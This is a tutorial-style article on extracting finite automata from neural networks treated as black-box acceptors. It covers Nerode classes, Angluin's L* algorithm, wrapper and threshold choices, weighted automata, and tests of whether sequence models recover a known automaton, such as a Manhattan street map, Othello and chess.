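# Neural networks as black-box acceptors: extracting formal models when the architecture is unknown

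## Background: formal languages, finite automata and networks that classify sequences

Automaton extraction builds a small formal machine that reproduces the decisions of a trained neural network. The network reads a sequence of symbols and accepts or rejects it. For example, it might classify a log of system events as normal or suspicious, or a string of characters as a valid or invalid date. In the black-box form of the problem, the analyst knows nothing about the network's design and can only feed it sequences and note the answers.

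Such a machine is useful because test accuracy is a poor guide to what a network has learned. *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, 2019) describes networks that learned from millions of examples and scored 100 per cent on very large test sets, yet still misclassified random sequences. A test set can cover only some of the infinitely many possible sequences, while an explicit machine gives an answer for all of them. A person can also draw the machine, simplify it and check it against a rule.

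### Languages and finite automata

An alphabet, written Σ, is a finite set of symbols. A word is any finite sequence of those symbols, including the empty word, which has no symbols. A language is any set of words, even if they have no meaning and follow no grammar.

The example throughout is the language (ab)* over the alphabet {a, b}. The star means "repeat zero or more times", so the language contains the empty word, ab, abab, ababab and so on, but not a, ba, aab or abba.

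A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, decides whether a word belongs to a language by reading it once, left to right, with a fixed amount of memory. It has five parts: a finite set of states, an alphabet, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives the next state for every pair of state and symbol. The DFA accepts a word if it stands in an accepting state after the last symbol. For (ab)* three states are enough:

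| State | next state on a | next state on b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start, accepting) | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |

On abab the machine passes through states 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and accepts. On aba it stops in state 1 and rejects. On abba it passes through states 0, 1, 0, 2, 2 and rejects. State 0 means that every pair so far is complete, state 1 that the last a still needs a b, and state 2 that the string has already broken the pattern, which no further symbols can fix. However long the input is, the machine retains only which of these three states it is in.

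A language is regular if some DFA recognises it exactly. The table shows that (ab)* is regular. Every finite language is also regular, because an automaton can keep a separate state for each prefix of each word in the language. This is why the theory allows words of unlimited length. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) point out in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* that a maximum length makes every language finite, which removes many of the distinctions between kinds of language.

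The language (ab)*, written with 1 and 0 in place of a and b, is the second of the seven Tomita grammars, a set of small regular languages from 1982 that researchers still use as a benchmark. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, note that the automata for all seven have between three and six states, and that for some of the grammars, including (ab)*, the numbers of accepted and rejected words are extremely unbalanced. There are 2,047 words of length ten or less over two letters, and (ab)* contains six of them, so a network that rejected every word would classify 99.7 per cent correctly.

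If a is an opening bracket and b a closing one, then (ab)* is the language of balanced brackets without nesting, such as ()(). Dyck-1 is the language of all balanced brackets, nested to any depth, so it also contains aabb and aababb. No DFA recognises Dyck-1. A DFA with n states must end up in the same state after reading two different numbers of opening brackets, i < j, because there are n + 1 possible counts from 0 to n and only n states. Adding i closing brackets then balances the first word but not the second, yet the DFA has to give both the same answer.

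Dyck-1 is non-regular only because its nesting depth is unlimited. If nesting may go no deeper than D, the language is regular, because a DFA can use one state for each depth from 0 to D and one more for failure. The language (ab)* is the case D = 1, with three states. But unlimited nesting is common in the languages people train networks on. Da Silva and Yovine (2026) remark in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* that arithmetic expressions and the syntax of programming languages are non-regular for the same reason as Dyck-1.

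### How a network accepts or rejects a word

A recurrent neural network reads a word much as a DFA does, one symbol after another, and carries a summary forward. The summary is a list of numbers, the hidden state. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, describe the whole device with two functions. An update function g takes the current hidden state and the next symbol, coded as a vector, and returns the new hidden state:

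h(t+1) = g(h(t), x(t+1)).

A classification function f then maps a hidden state to accept or reject. To process abab, the network starts from a fixed initial state h(0), applies g four times, and applies f to h(4). Training sets the weights in g and f. The popular LSTM and GRU variants use a more elaborate g, with gates that control what the hidden state keeps and drops.

A recurrent network of this kind is so similar to a DFA that Weiss and colleagues call it a deterministic state machine, though possibly an infinite one. The DFA for (ab)* is always in one of three states, whereas a hidden state is a point in a space of perhaps hundreds of dimensions. The points that the network reaches after ab, abab and ababab need not coincide, and there is no guarantee that they lie near each other or behave alike.

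A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has no such running summary and instead processes all the symbols of the word at once. It turns each symbol into a vector and adds a second vector that encodes the symbol's position. A fixed number of layers then revises these vectors. For each position, a layer computes a weight for every position in the word from a dot product of two learned projections, and rescales the weights to sum to one. It then takes the weighted average of vectors computed from those positions. This operation is called attention. A small feed-forward network then processes the result at each position separately. Language models that generate text usually add a mask, which limits attention at each position to that position and earlier ones.

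To get a decision, an output layer takes the vector v at one agreed position, usually the last, and computes

p = σ(u · v + b),

where u and b are learned and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In the convention that Strobl and colleagues give, the transformer accepts if p is at least 1/2. Recurrent networks commonly end in a threshold of the same sort.

To recognise (ab)*, a recurrent network could track which of its three states the DFA is in. A transformer could instead compare each symbol with its left-hand neighbour, in parallel, and reject the word if any two neighbours match, if it begins with b, or if it ends with a. Both procedures classify every word correctly, so a trained network's answers alone may not show whether it follows either one.

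The source language is the one that generated the training examples, and the language of the network is the set of all words the network accepts. If training went perfectly, they are the same. But a network trained on words of (ab)* only up to length ten might accept abba, or start rejecting correct words at length 200. An automaton that accurately describes the source language can then be a poor model of the network.

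### Access and queries

Black-box access means that the analyst can only submit words and see whether the network accepts or rejects them. White-box access adds the network's weights and internal activations, such as the hidden states h(t).

A membership query asks whether the network accepts a given word, such as abab. An equivalence query proposes a complete model and asks whether it agrees with the network on every word. If it does not, the query also asks for a counterexample, which is a word on which the two disagree. For example, if the network has learned (ab)* perfectly and the proposed model accepts every word of even length, then aa is a counterexample.

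A membership query takes only one run of the network, but an equivalence query covers infinitely many words. No network has a built-in way to answer equivalence queries, so the analyst has to find a substitute.

### From clustered hidden states to questions alone

The idea that a neural network is a kind of finite machine predates the networks described above. Wang and colleagues trace it to a chapter in Marvin Minsky's 1967 book *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines*. Extraction from trained networks became a research topic in the early 1990s, largely through C. Lee Giles and his collaborators. This work was white-box from the start. It relied on the observation that when a recurrent network has learned a regular language well, its hidden states tend to cluster, and the clusters seem to correspond to the states of a DFA.

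Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave a procedure for extracting a finite automaton from a recurrent network. Each of the N hidden neurons in their networks produced a number between 0 and 1. They divided that range into q equal intervals, which splits the space of hidden states into q^N cells, and treated each cell as a candidate state of the automaton. Starting from the network's initial state, they fed in symbols in breadth-first order. Each symbol added a transition, and also a new state if it led to a cell they had not yet reached. They marked a state as accepting if one designated neuron exceeded 0.5 there. When no new cells appeared, they reduced the result to the smallest equivalent DFA.

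Different values of q can give different automata, so they chose the smallest automaton that classified every training word correctly. To test this choice, they labelled training words with a random ten-state DFA and trained networks with eight hidden neurons on them. After 1,000 training words, the networks misclassified on average 0.84 per cent of the words of up to 15 symbols and 4.59 per cent of random words of 1,000 symbols. The smallest consistent automata misclassified on average 0.02 per cent of the long words. With 300 training words, the average error rates on long words were 25.89 per cent for the networks and 12.39 per cent for the automata.

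That result is impressive, since the aim was to recover the source language. It is less useful to someone who wants to know what the network does. An automaton that classifies the source language more accurately than its network must disagree with it on some strings, and each disagreement is an error in the automaton's description of the network.

Another weakness of the method is that the analyst fixes the grid before extraction begins, so the procedure cannot detect when two hidden states in the same cell lead to different outputs on the same later input. A finer grid helps, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of neurons. With two intervals per neuron, eight neurons give 256 cells and a thousand give 2^1000. Omlin and Giles had already argued that the search visits only a small part of the grid, but Weiss and colleagues judged that the approach still does not scale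 to networks of modern size. Other groups replaced the grid with standard clustering algorithms such as k-means, where the difficulty becomes choosing the number of clusters.

In the wider field of rule extraction, which covers networks of all kinds, *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) introduced a taxonomy that sorts methods by translucency, or how much they use the network's internals. "Decompositional" methods build rules from individual neurons, "pedagogical" methods treat the network as a black box and learn only from its outputs, and "eclectic" methods mix the two. Later work added the label "compositional" for methods that analyze groups of neurons together, which include clustering hidden states.

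Pedagogical extraction was already in use in 1995. The TREPAN algorithm, which Craven and Shavlik (1995) presented in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, queries a trained network and builds a decision tree that approximates it. Decision trees, however, are poorly suited to sequences of unlimited length. In *A Machine Learning Method for Extracting Symbolic Knowledge from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Vahed and Omlin (2004) inferred DFAs from a recurrent network's input-output behaviour alone. They worried that the shortcuts that make clustering computationally feasible may yield an automaton that disagrees with the network even on its training words.

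Vahed and Omlin had a black-box method for extracting automata well before 2018, but it had no way to choose which words to query. According to Mayr, they labelled every word up to a given length and gave the results to a learning algorithm. This is manageable with two letters and a maximum length of ten, which gives about two thousand words. With twenty letters, there are about ten trillion words of length ten alone.

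The remedy had existed since 1987 in Dana Angluin's L*, an algorithm that learns the smallest DFA for a regular language from membership and equivalence queries, choosing each query based on earlier answers. Two groups applied it to neural networks within weeks of each other. At a conference in July 2018, Weiss and colleagues presented a method that uses the trained recurrent network to answer membership queries and replaces the equivalence query with a comparison against a simplified model of the network's hidden states. This comparison requires white-box access and a recurrent network.

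In August 2018, Mayr and Yovine's *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks* did without both. It replaced the equivalence query with a test on randomly drawn words, so the procedure works on anything that accepts or rejects words. The resulting DFA is only probably and approximately correct, meaning that, with a confidence the analyst chooses in advance, it disagrees with the network on at most a small chosen fraction of words drawn from the same distribution. L* might also never stop if the network's language is not regular, so Mayr's extended version caps the number of states and the length of the queries.

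Mayr's 2019 experiments all used LSTM networks, so they made little use of the algorithm's independence from architecture. That independence matters more for transformers, which have no recurrent state to search. When da Silva and Yovine extracted models of bracket languages from transformers in 2026, they kept the random test but changed the kind of model, since no DFA can recognize Dyck-1.

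## What it means to treat a network as a Boolean acceptor

A Boolean acceptor is a function T: Σ* → {0,1}, where Σ* is the set of all words over a fixed alphabet Σ. It returns 1 to accept a word and 0 to reject it. Da Silva and Yovine assume only that their transformers are functions of this kind.

A network rarely computes T by itself. A classifier typically returns a number between 0 and 1, and a language model returns a probability for each possible next symbol. Someone has to write the wrapper, the code around the network that turns its raw output into a single accept or reject. The wrapper also has to put the word into a form that the network can read. So

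T(w) = D(N(E(w))),

where E encodes the word w, N is the network and D makes the decision. An extracted automaton describes all three together. If the analyst changes D, the automaton may change too, even though every weight in the network is the same as before.

### Choices in the wrapper

The analyst first has to decide what counts as a symbol. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on chess games in a notation where e2e4 moves a piece from square e2 to square e4. The input is split into tokens, one for each square and one for each piece that a pawn can become. Using these tokens as Σ gives 68 symbols, but most words over Σ are not sequences of moves, and the automaton has to describe what the network does with half-finished moves. Using whole moves instead gives nearly two thousand symbols, and each state of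 a DFA needs a transition for every one.

Grouping inputs keeps the alphabet small, but T may then no longer be a function. Suppose the network classifies system logs, and the analyst uses one symbol for every failed login, whatever the time or user name. Two logs that the network classifies differently can then become the same word. Analysts usually fix this by picking one concrete event to represent each symbol, but the automaton then describes the network's behaviour only on those representatives.

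A cut-off θ turns the score into a bit, so that T accepts w if the score p(w) is at least θ. Raising θ can only remove words from the language, but this can turn a non-regular language into a regular one. For example, a network might give 0.9 to every word of (ab)*, 0.6 to every other word of Dyck-1, and 0.1 to everything else. With a cut-off of 0.8, its language is (ab)*, which a three-state DFA recognizes. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 makes the language the whole of Dyck-1, which no DFA recognizes.

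T must also give the same word the same answer every time. A network with fixed weights does this, apart from small rounding differences between machines. A system that picks its output at random or remembers earlier queries does not. Balogh and Jelasity saw the effect of random choice in their chess models. When the models always made the most probable choice, a game against a fixed opponent always went the same way. When the models drew at random from the four most probable options, the researchers ran each evaluation three times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

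An analyst who cannot switch the randomness off can take a majority vote over repeated runs, which defines a new T. If the system accepts a word in 90 per cent of runs, a vote of five still gives the wrong bit in about 86 of 10,000 queries. The error rate is much higher for words that the system accepts about half the time.

The last choice is how to handle long words. A recurrent network can in principle read a word of any length, but many transformers have a learned vector for each position only up to a fixed limit. The wrapper needs a rule for longer words, and the simplest is to reject them. The language is then finite, and therefore regular, whatever the network does.

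This is of limited help because the DFA may be enormous. With a limit of 100 symbols, (ab)* needs 102 states instead of three, since the automaton must also count the symbols read. Dyck-1 needs 1,327 states, because the automaton must track both the nesting depth and the number of symbols read. The language of 100-letter words whose second half repeats the first needs far more. After 50 letters the automaton must remember all of them, because different first halves need different endings. With a two-letter alphabet, this takes at least 2^50 states, more than a quadrillion.

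For this reason analysts usually ignore the limit, treat T as if it were defined on all words, and look for a pattern that a small model can capture. But the network may behave differently on long words. Balogh and Jelasity trained their chess models on games of up to 150 moves and found that many of them, especially some trained on the largest datasets, suddenly became extremely unreliable past that length. An analyst who queried only shorter games would miss this.

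Some networks have no such problem because they read a fixed number n of yes-or-no inputs, such as the answers on a form. T is then a Boolean function of n variables, T: {0,1}^n → {0,1}, and a table with 2^n rows describes it completely. With 20 inputs, the analyst can run the network on all 1,048,576 rows, but with 60 inputs the table has more than 10^18 rows, which is too many to test.

### What a single bit leaves out

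With a cut-off of 0.5, the wrapper returns the same answer for a score of 0.51 as for a score of 0.99. An analyst who can see the scores learns more from each query, and several extraction methods use them while still treating the network as a black box.

Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018), in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, start from a function f that gives each word a real number. They approximate it with a weighted automaton, which carries a list of numbers from symbol to symbol where a DFA carries a single state. With r states, it consists of a row of r starting weights α₀, an r × r matrix M_σ for each symbol σ, and a column of r final weights α∞. The value of the word σ₁σ₂…σₘ is

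α₀ M_σ₁ M_σ₂ … M_σₘ α∞.

One of their examples has two states, with α₀ = (1, 0) and α∞ = (0, 1/4). The rows of M_a are (1/2, 1/6) and (0, 1/4), and those of M_b are (0, 1/3) and (1/4, 1/4). For the string ab, multiplying (1, 0) by M_a gives (1/2, 1/6), multiplying that by M_b gives (1/24, 5/24), and multiplying that by α∞ gives the string's value, 5/96, or about 0.052.

One way to build a weighted automaton from a network uses the Hankel matrix, a table with a row for every prefix u, a column for every suffix v, and the network's output f(uv) in each cell. By a theorem from the 1970s, a weighted automaton can compute f if and only if this infinite table has finite rank, meaning that every row is a weighted sum of some finite set of rows. The rank is the smallest number of states such an automaton can have.

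Ayache and colleagues fill in a finite part of the table, H, by querying the network on every combination of sampled prefixes and suffixes. For each symbol σ they fill in a second table, H_σ, whose cells hold f(uσv). They then approximate H by a product PS of two matrices of rank r and compute M_σ = P⁺ H_σ S⁺, where ⁺ marks a generalised inverse. They compute the starting and final weights in the same way from the row and column of the empty word.

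They tried this on recurrent networks trained on 48 synthetic datasets and two real ones. The automaton's probabilities were remarkably close to the network's on all but two of the synthetic problems. They were also close in some cases where the network had learned its source language badly, so the method was reproducing the network, not just the source. In the problems where they varied the number of states, about 25 states were nearly enough. The automata are harder to read than a DFA because many states are active at once. They can also give negative values to words. With many states, this happened for more than 40 per cent of the evaluation words in a dataset of truck fuel consumption.

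*Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) uses an adapted version of L* to extract probabilistic deterministic automata from language models. Such an automaton has a single active state, like a DFA, but each state assigns a probability to every possible next symbol. A membership query returns the probability of a word's last symbol given the symbols before it. It doesn't return the probability of the whole word, because that shrinks towards zero as the word grows, which would make all long words look alike.

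A network may give slightly different probabilities after every prefix, so an exact comparison would put each prefix in its own state. Weiss and colleagues therefore count two probabilities as equal if they differ by at most a tolerance t. This relation is not transitive. With t = 0.1, 0.50 matches 0.58 and 0.58 matches 0.66, but 0.50 does not match 0.66. So the algorithm has to keep splitting its groups of prefixes until all members of a group match each other and each symbol leads from a group to only one group. Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024), in *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, later worked out what it means for a language model to be regular in this probabilistic sense.

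A simpler approach is to sort the scores into a few intervals. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023), in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, did this in their winning entry to the 2023 TAYSIR competition in extracting simple models from trained networks. Their example has nine scores, which they sort and cut into three groups of three:

| Interval | scores | mean |
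|---|---|---|
| b1 | 0.01, 0.015, 0.02 | 0.015 |
| b2 | 0.4, 0.45, 0.5 | 0.45 |
| b3 | 0.7, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.83 |

Each new score goes to the interval with the nearest mean, so the scores 0.01, 0.3, 0.5, 0.99, 0.2 become b1, b2, b2, b3, b1. Standard automata learning then works unchanged, except that each state of the learned machine carries one of three labels instead of accept or reject. The machine's numerical output is the mean of the interval it has reached. More intervals make the model more accurate but also larger and slower to learn. Muškardin and colleagues used between 10 and 20 intervals for nine of their ten networks and 200 for the other.

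A Boolean acceptor is the two-interval case, except that the analyst chooses the boundary instead of deriving it from the data. This discards a lot of information, but some systems return only a yes-or-no answer. A mail filter, for instance, may only deliver or block each message, and the analyst may care only about whether it blocks the right ones.

### Language models as acceptors

Language models need a more elaborate wrapper because they learn to continue a text, not to accept or reject it. The most direct method is to ask the model for a verdict. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, gave language models statements about who sits where in a row of seats, such as that person A is in seat 1, and asked whether a further statement could also be true. The models could reason at length before answering, and a program extracted the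 verdict that followed the keyword "Answer:". The wording of the question is then part of T, so changing it may change the accepted language. The wrapper also needs a rule for replies that contain no verdict.

With access to the model's probabilities, the analyst can use a threshold instead. Write m(x | s) for the probability that the model gives to symbol x after the sequence s. For a small number ε, T accepts the word w₁w₂…wₙ if

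m(wᵢ | w₁…wᵢ₋₁) ≥ ε for every i from 1 to n,

and if the model also gives at least ε to the marker that ends a sequence after wₙ. Without the condition on the end marker, T would accept every prefix of any word it accepts, so it could not accept abab and reject aba.

Vafa and colleagues point out that sequence models in practice give every sequence some probability above zero, so T would accept everything if it accepted each word the model could generate. A threshold on the probability of the whole word can reject long words that are correct. A model that gives 0.9 to the right symbol at each step gives a correct word of 100 symbols a probability of about 0.00003. The threshold on each symbol avoids both problems, though it cannot separate rare symbols from illegal ones. With ε = 0.01, at most 100 symbols can pass after any prefix, even if a thousand are legal.

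A third method accepts a symbol if it is among the k that the model ranks highest at that point. This top-k rule works badly when the number of legal symbols varies. In (ab)*, only b is legal after a, but after ab the word may end or continue with a. With k = 2, the rule accepts an illegal symbol after a, and with k = 1 it rejects a legal option after ab. No value of k produces (ab)*, even if the model always ranks legal symbols above illegal ones. The top-p rule lets the number vary by accepting the smallest set of top-ranked symbols whose probabilities add up to more than p.

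Developers also apply such rules while a model generates text, sometimes together with an automaton that dictates the format. The excluded symbols then have a probability of exactly zero. *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) adapted the extraction of probabilistic automata to handle these zeros.

### Testing sequence models against a known automaton

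Vafa and colleagues used the threshold method to test whether networks trained on example sequences recover the underlying automaton. Their main case was the street map of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns as compass directions. A DFA defines the valid sequences. Its states are pairs of current intersection and destination, about 21 million in all. The researchers trained transformers on shortest paths between the endpoints of real taxi rides, on shortest paths with simulated traffic, and on random walks.

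All three networks scored close to 100 per cent on the usual test, which checks whether the model's top choice for the next turn is legal. Vafa and colleagues show how weak this test is with a variant of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a model that ignores the board and gives each column a probability of 1/7 still picks a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

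In a DFA, two words that lead to the same state must have exactly the same accepted continuations. Compression precision measures how well a model meets this requirement on longer continuations. The test takes two random routes to the same state, samples 30 continuations from the model after the first route, and checks that every symbol in them also passes the threshold after the second. A pair of routes scores 0 if any symbol fails, and compression precision is the average score over all pairs.

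Two words that lead to different states, on the other hand, should differ in at least one continuation. Distinction recall is the share of the truly distinguishing continuations that the model also treats as distinguishing. Distinction precision is the share of the model's own distinguishing continuations that are correct. With ε = 0.01 the results were:

| Training routes | legal next turn | compression precision | distinction precision | distinction recall |
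|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random walks could tell different states apart, but for half the states it treated two routes to the same place differently. When the researchers compared only one-symbol continuations, it scored 100 per cent on compression.

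These scores depend on the wrapper as well as the network. Vafa and colleagues repeated the tests on smaller samples with other thresholds, and for the random-walk network they found:

| ε | compression precision | distinction precision | distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

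At the lowest threshold, T accepts almost anything, so two routes to the same place nearly always agree, but so do two routes to different places. No threshold gave a perfect result, and neither did top-k or top-p rules, so it seems safe to conclude that the network had not recovered the map. How far it fell short is much less certain, because it looks considerably better at ε = 0.0001 than at the 0.01 used for the main results.

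In a separate experiment that needed no threshold, the researchers followed each network's most probable turn at every step, but sometimes replaced it with the legal turn the network ranked lowest. With no replacements, the network trained on shortest paths produced valid routes 99 per cent of the time. This fell to 66 per cent when they replaced 1 per cent of turns, and to 6 per cent when they replaced 10 per cent. The random-walk network produced valid routes 93 per cent of the time even when they replaced half of all turns. This matches the ranking in the first table, which is good evidence that the scores measure something real about the networks.

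The pattern was similar for the board game Othello. A transformer trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression precision and 0.27 on distinction recall, while one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 and 1.00. In the seating puzzles, GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression precision and 0.56 on distinction recall. The best compression precision among the eight language models was 0.53. These models are now old, and their scores don't show how current models would perform.

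Balogh and Jelasity object that the threshold is ad hoc, and their 2026 study of chess does not use one. They call a model sound if the move it actually makes is legal after every valid sequence of moves, so one game in which it makes an illegal move shows that it is unsound. To find such games, they had an opponent choose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. They trained 24 models, using four training methods on each of six datasets, and none was sound.

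Models trained on the largest datasets made legal moves at least 99.75 per cent of the time on ordinary test games. But against this opponent, a model trained on ten million random games made an illegal move in 97 per cent of games. A model trained on 16 million human games did so in about 39 per cent of games that began with openings from its training data, and in 86 per cent of games that began with 60 random legal moves.

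The decision rule still matters in this test. When the model trained on human games drew from its four most probable options instead of always taking the most probable, its failure rate from the familiar openings rose from about 39 to 65 per cent. The test also covers only the moves a model makes, so it cannot detect legal moves that the model would never make, and a model that produced only one legal move in each position would pass.

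## The smallest automaton behind a set of answers, and how queries find it

Once an analyst has chosen a wrapper, the network is a function T from words to 0 and 1. T alone determines whether any DFA can reproduce the network's decisions and, if so, which DFA is the smallest. The proof, from the 1950s, groups words by which continuations lead to acceptance.

### Words that no continuation separates

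Take two words u and v and add the same continuation w to both. If the network accepts uw but rejects vw, or the other way round, then w separates u from v. Two words are equivalent if no continuation separates them:

T(uw) = T(vw) for every word w, including the empty word λ.

A Nerode class, which takes its name from the mathematician Anil Nerode, consists of a word and all the words equivalent to it. If the network's language is exactly (ab)*, there are three classes:

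| Class | words in the class | continuations that the network then accepts |
|---|---|---|
| [λ] | λ, ab, abab, … | λ, ab, abab, … |
| [a] | a, aba, ababa, … | b, bab, babab, … |
| [b] | all other words, such as b, aa, abba | none |

The empty continuation separates [λ] from the other two classes, because the network accepts λ but rejects a and b. The continuation b separates [a] from [b], because the network accepts ab and rejects bb. No continuation separates two words in the same class. For example, b and aabab are equivalent because the network rejects both, whatever continuation is added.

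By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a language is regular exactly when it has finitely many Nerode classes, and its smallest DFA then has one state per class. Rabin and Scott (1959) present the theorem in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* and describe an automaton as a black box with a keyboard for typing in questions and a light for the answer. They were "not concerned with how the machine is built but with what it can do".

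They also gave an earlier version by John Myhill, which allows extra symbols on both sides of a word. This version makes finer distinctions. The empty word and ab now differ, because putting a before and b after each gives ab, which is in (ab)\*, and aabb, which is not. The language (ab)\* has six Myhill classes. Rabin and Scott preferred Nerode's version because a DFA with r states can produce up to r^r of Myhill's classes but never more than r of Nerode's.

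For the first half of the proof, suppose that a DFA with r states recognises the language. If u and v take it to the same state, then uw and vw also take it to the same state for every w, so no continuation separates u from v. All the words that lead to one state are therefore in the same class, so there are at most r classes.

If there are finitely many classes, they form the states of a DFA. It starts in [λ], the symbol x leads from [u] to [ux], and [u] accepts if T(u) = 1. It does not matter which word u represents the class, because if some w separated ux from vx, then xw would separate u from v, and u and v would be in different classes. For (ab)*, this gives the three-state DFA from the background section, with [λ] as state 0, [a] as state 1 and [b] as state 2.

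No other DFA of that size recognises the language, except copies with the states renamed. A three-state DFA for (ab)* has to use one state for each class, and the classes determine the transitions. For example, adding a to any word in [λ] gives a word in [a], so the a-transition from the state for [λ] must go to the state for [a].

This argument doesn't depend on layers or weights. An LSTM, a transformer and a lookup table that give the same answers have the same Nerode classes and, if there are finitely many classes, the same minimal DFA. Dyck-1 has infinitely many classes because each nesting depth has its own, so no DFA can recognize it.

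Even a finite number of states can be inconveniently large. For example, take all words over {a, b} whose tenth symbol from the end is a. A transformer could recognise this language by attending to one position. A DFA reads the word from left to right, and the word could end at any point, so its state has to record the last ten symbols, which takes 1,024 states. The size of the minimal DFA is the number of kinds of prefix that must be told apart to answer correctly however the word continues, and this may have little to do with the complexity of the network's own method.

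### A class of histories is not an internal state

The minimal DFA does not show what happens inside the network. For example, a recurrent network could recognise (ab)* perfectly while also storing the length of the word in one of its hidden numbers. Its hidden state would never repeat, so it would pass through infinitely many states, but its language would still have three classes.

If two words bring a recurrent network to exactly the same hidden state, the network must treat all their continuations alike, so the words are equivalent. Equivalent words can reach different hidden states, so the hidden states subdivide the Nerode classes. A transformer that compares neighbouring symbols has no running state, but aba is still in [a]. This means only that the network accepts aba followed by b, bab, babab and so on, and rejects it followed by anything else.

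Edward F. Moore studied this limit in 1956, in "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines". He asked what an experimenter could conclude about the inside of a finite machine by feeding in symbols and watching the outputs. No experiment can separate machines that differ inside but respond identically to every input. For instance, replacing state 2 in the DFA for (ab)* with two rejecting states that lead only to each other produces a four-state machine that gives the same answers. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show a two-state and a five-state machine that are indistinguishable in this way.

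Moore proved that among all the machines that behave like a given one, exactly one is smallest. He assumed that each state could be reached from every other, because his experimenter could not restart the machine. An analyst who can restart it before each query does not need that assumption. *Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra* (2022) quotes Davide Sangiorgi, who credits Huffman in 1954 and Moore in 1956 with the procedure for shrinking a known automaton to its minimal form.

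Moore also proved that for any finite experiment on a machine, some other machine would give the same results in that experiment but behave differently in another. So although all of the network's answers together determine the minimal DFA, no finite number of them does unless the analyst knows something more.

A limit on the number of states would make a finite set of answers enough to identify the language. Suppose two DFAs have at most n states each and accept different languages. We can group all their states, up to 2n of them, by which continuations of length up to k lead to acceptance. At k = 0 there are two groups, accepting and rejecting. Each increase in k either splits a group or leaves the grouping fixed from then on. There can be at most 2n − 2 splits, so the DFAs must differ on some word of at most 2n − 2 symbols.

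If an analyst knew that the network's language had at most three classes, the answers on all 31 words of up to four letters over {a, b} would therefore identify the language. With a limit of 20 classes, the same method needs about 550 billion words, so a better method has to select which words to query.

### L* on the example language

Angluin (1987) presented L* in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* and proved that it learns any regular language exactly. A single continuation can prove that two words belong to different Nerode classes, but no finite number of continuations can prove that they belong to the same one. L* therefore treats words as equivalent until an answer separates them.

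The analyst records the answers in an observation table. Each row stands for a word, each column for a continuation, and each cell holds the network's answer on the word followed by the continuation. The upper rows are candidates for the states of the DFA. The lower rows stand for the upper rows' words extended by one symbol and show where the transitions go.

The table must be closed and consistent before the analyst can read a DFA off it. It is closed if every pattern of answers in the lower part also occurs in the upper part, so that every transition leads to a state. It is consistent if, whenever two upper rows have the same pattern, the rows for their extensions by the same symbol also have matching patterns. Otherwise one state would need two different transitions on that symbol.

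Mayr works through a run on (ab)*, assuming a network that has learned the language perfectly. The table starts with λ above, its extensions a and b below, and λ as the only column:

| Row | part | λ |
|---|---|---|
| λ | upper | 1 |
| a | lower | 0 |
| b | lower | 0 |

This took three membership queries. The table is not closed, because the pattern 0 occurs only in the lower part. L* moves one of the offending rows up, here a, and adds its extensions aa and ab, which take two more queries:

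| Row | part | λ |
|---|---|---|
| λ | upper | 1 |
| a | upper | 0 |
| b | lower | 0 |
| aa | lower | 0 |
| ab | lower | 1 |

Now the table is closed, and it is consistent because the two upper rows differ. It yields a first hypothesis with two states, where each transition goes to the upper row with the matching pattern:

| State | next state on a | next state on b |
|---|---|---|
| λ (start, accepting) | a | a |
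| a | a | λ |

This DFA classifies all five words in the table correctly. But it treats b like a, since the network rejects both, so it accepts bb. An equivalence query reveals the mistake by returning bb, the shortest possible counterexample.

L* then puts the counterexample and all its prefixes in the upper part, so b and bb join λ and a. Their extensions ba, bba and bbb go below. Filling in the λ column takes four more queries, for bb, ba, bba and bbb, and the answer is 0 each time. The table is still closed but no longer consistent. The rows for a and b both have the pattern 0, but adding b to them gives ab, which the network accepts, and bb, which it rejects. The symbol that exposed the difference becomes a new column:

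| Row | part | λ | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | upper | 1 | 0 |
| a | upper | 0 | 1 |
| b | upper | 0 | 0 |
| bb | upper | 0 | 0 |
| aa | lower | 0 | 0 |
| ab | lower | 1 | 0 |
| ba | lower | 0 | 0 |
| bba | lower | 0 | 0 |
| bbb | lower | 0 | 0 |

The table is closed and consistent, and its upper part has three row patterns, 10, 01 and 00. These correspond to the three Nerode classes, and the column headings λ and b are the two continuations that separated the classes earlier. Reading off the transitions gives the minimal DFA for (ab)*, and a second equivalence query confirms it.

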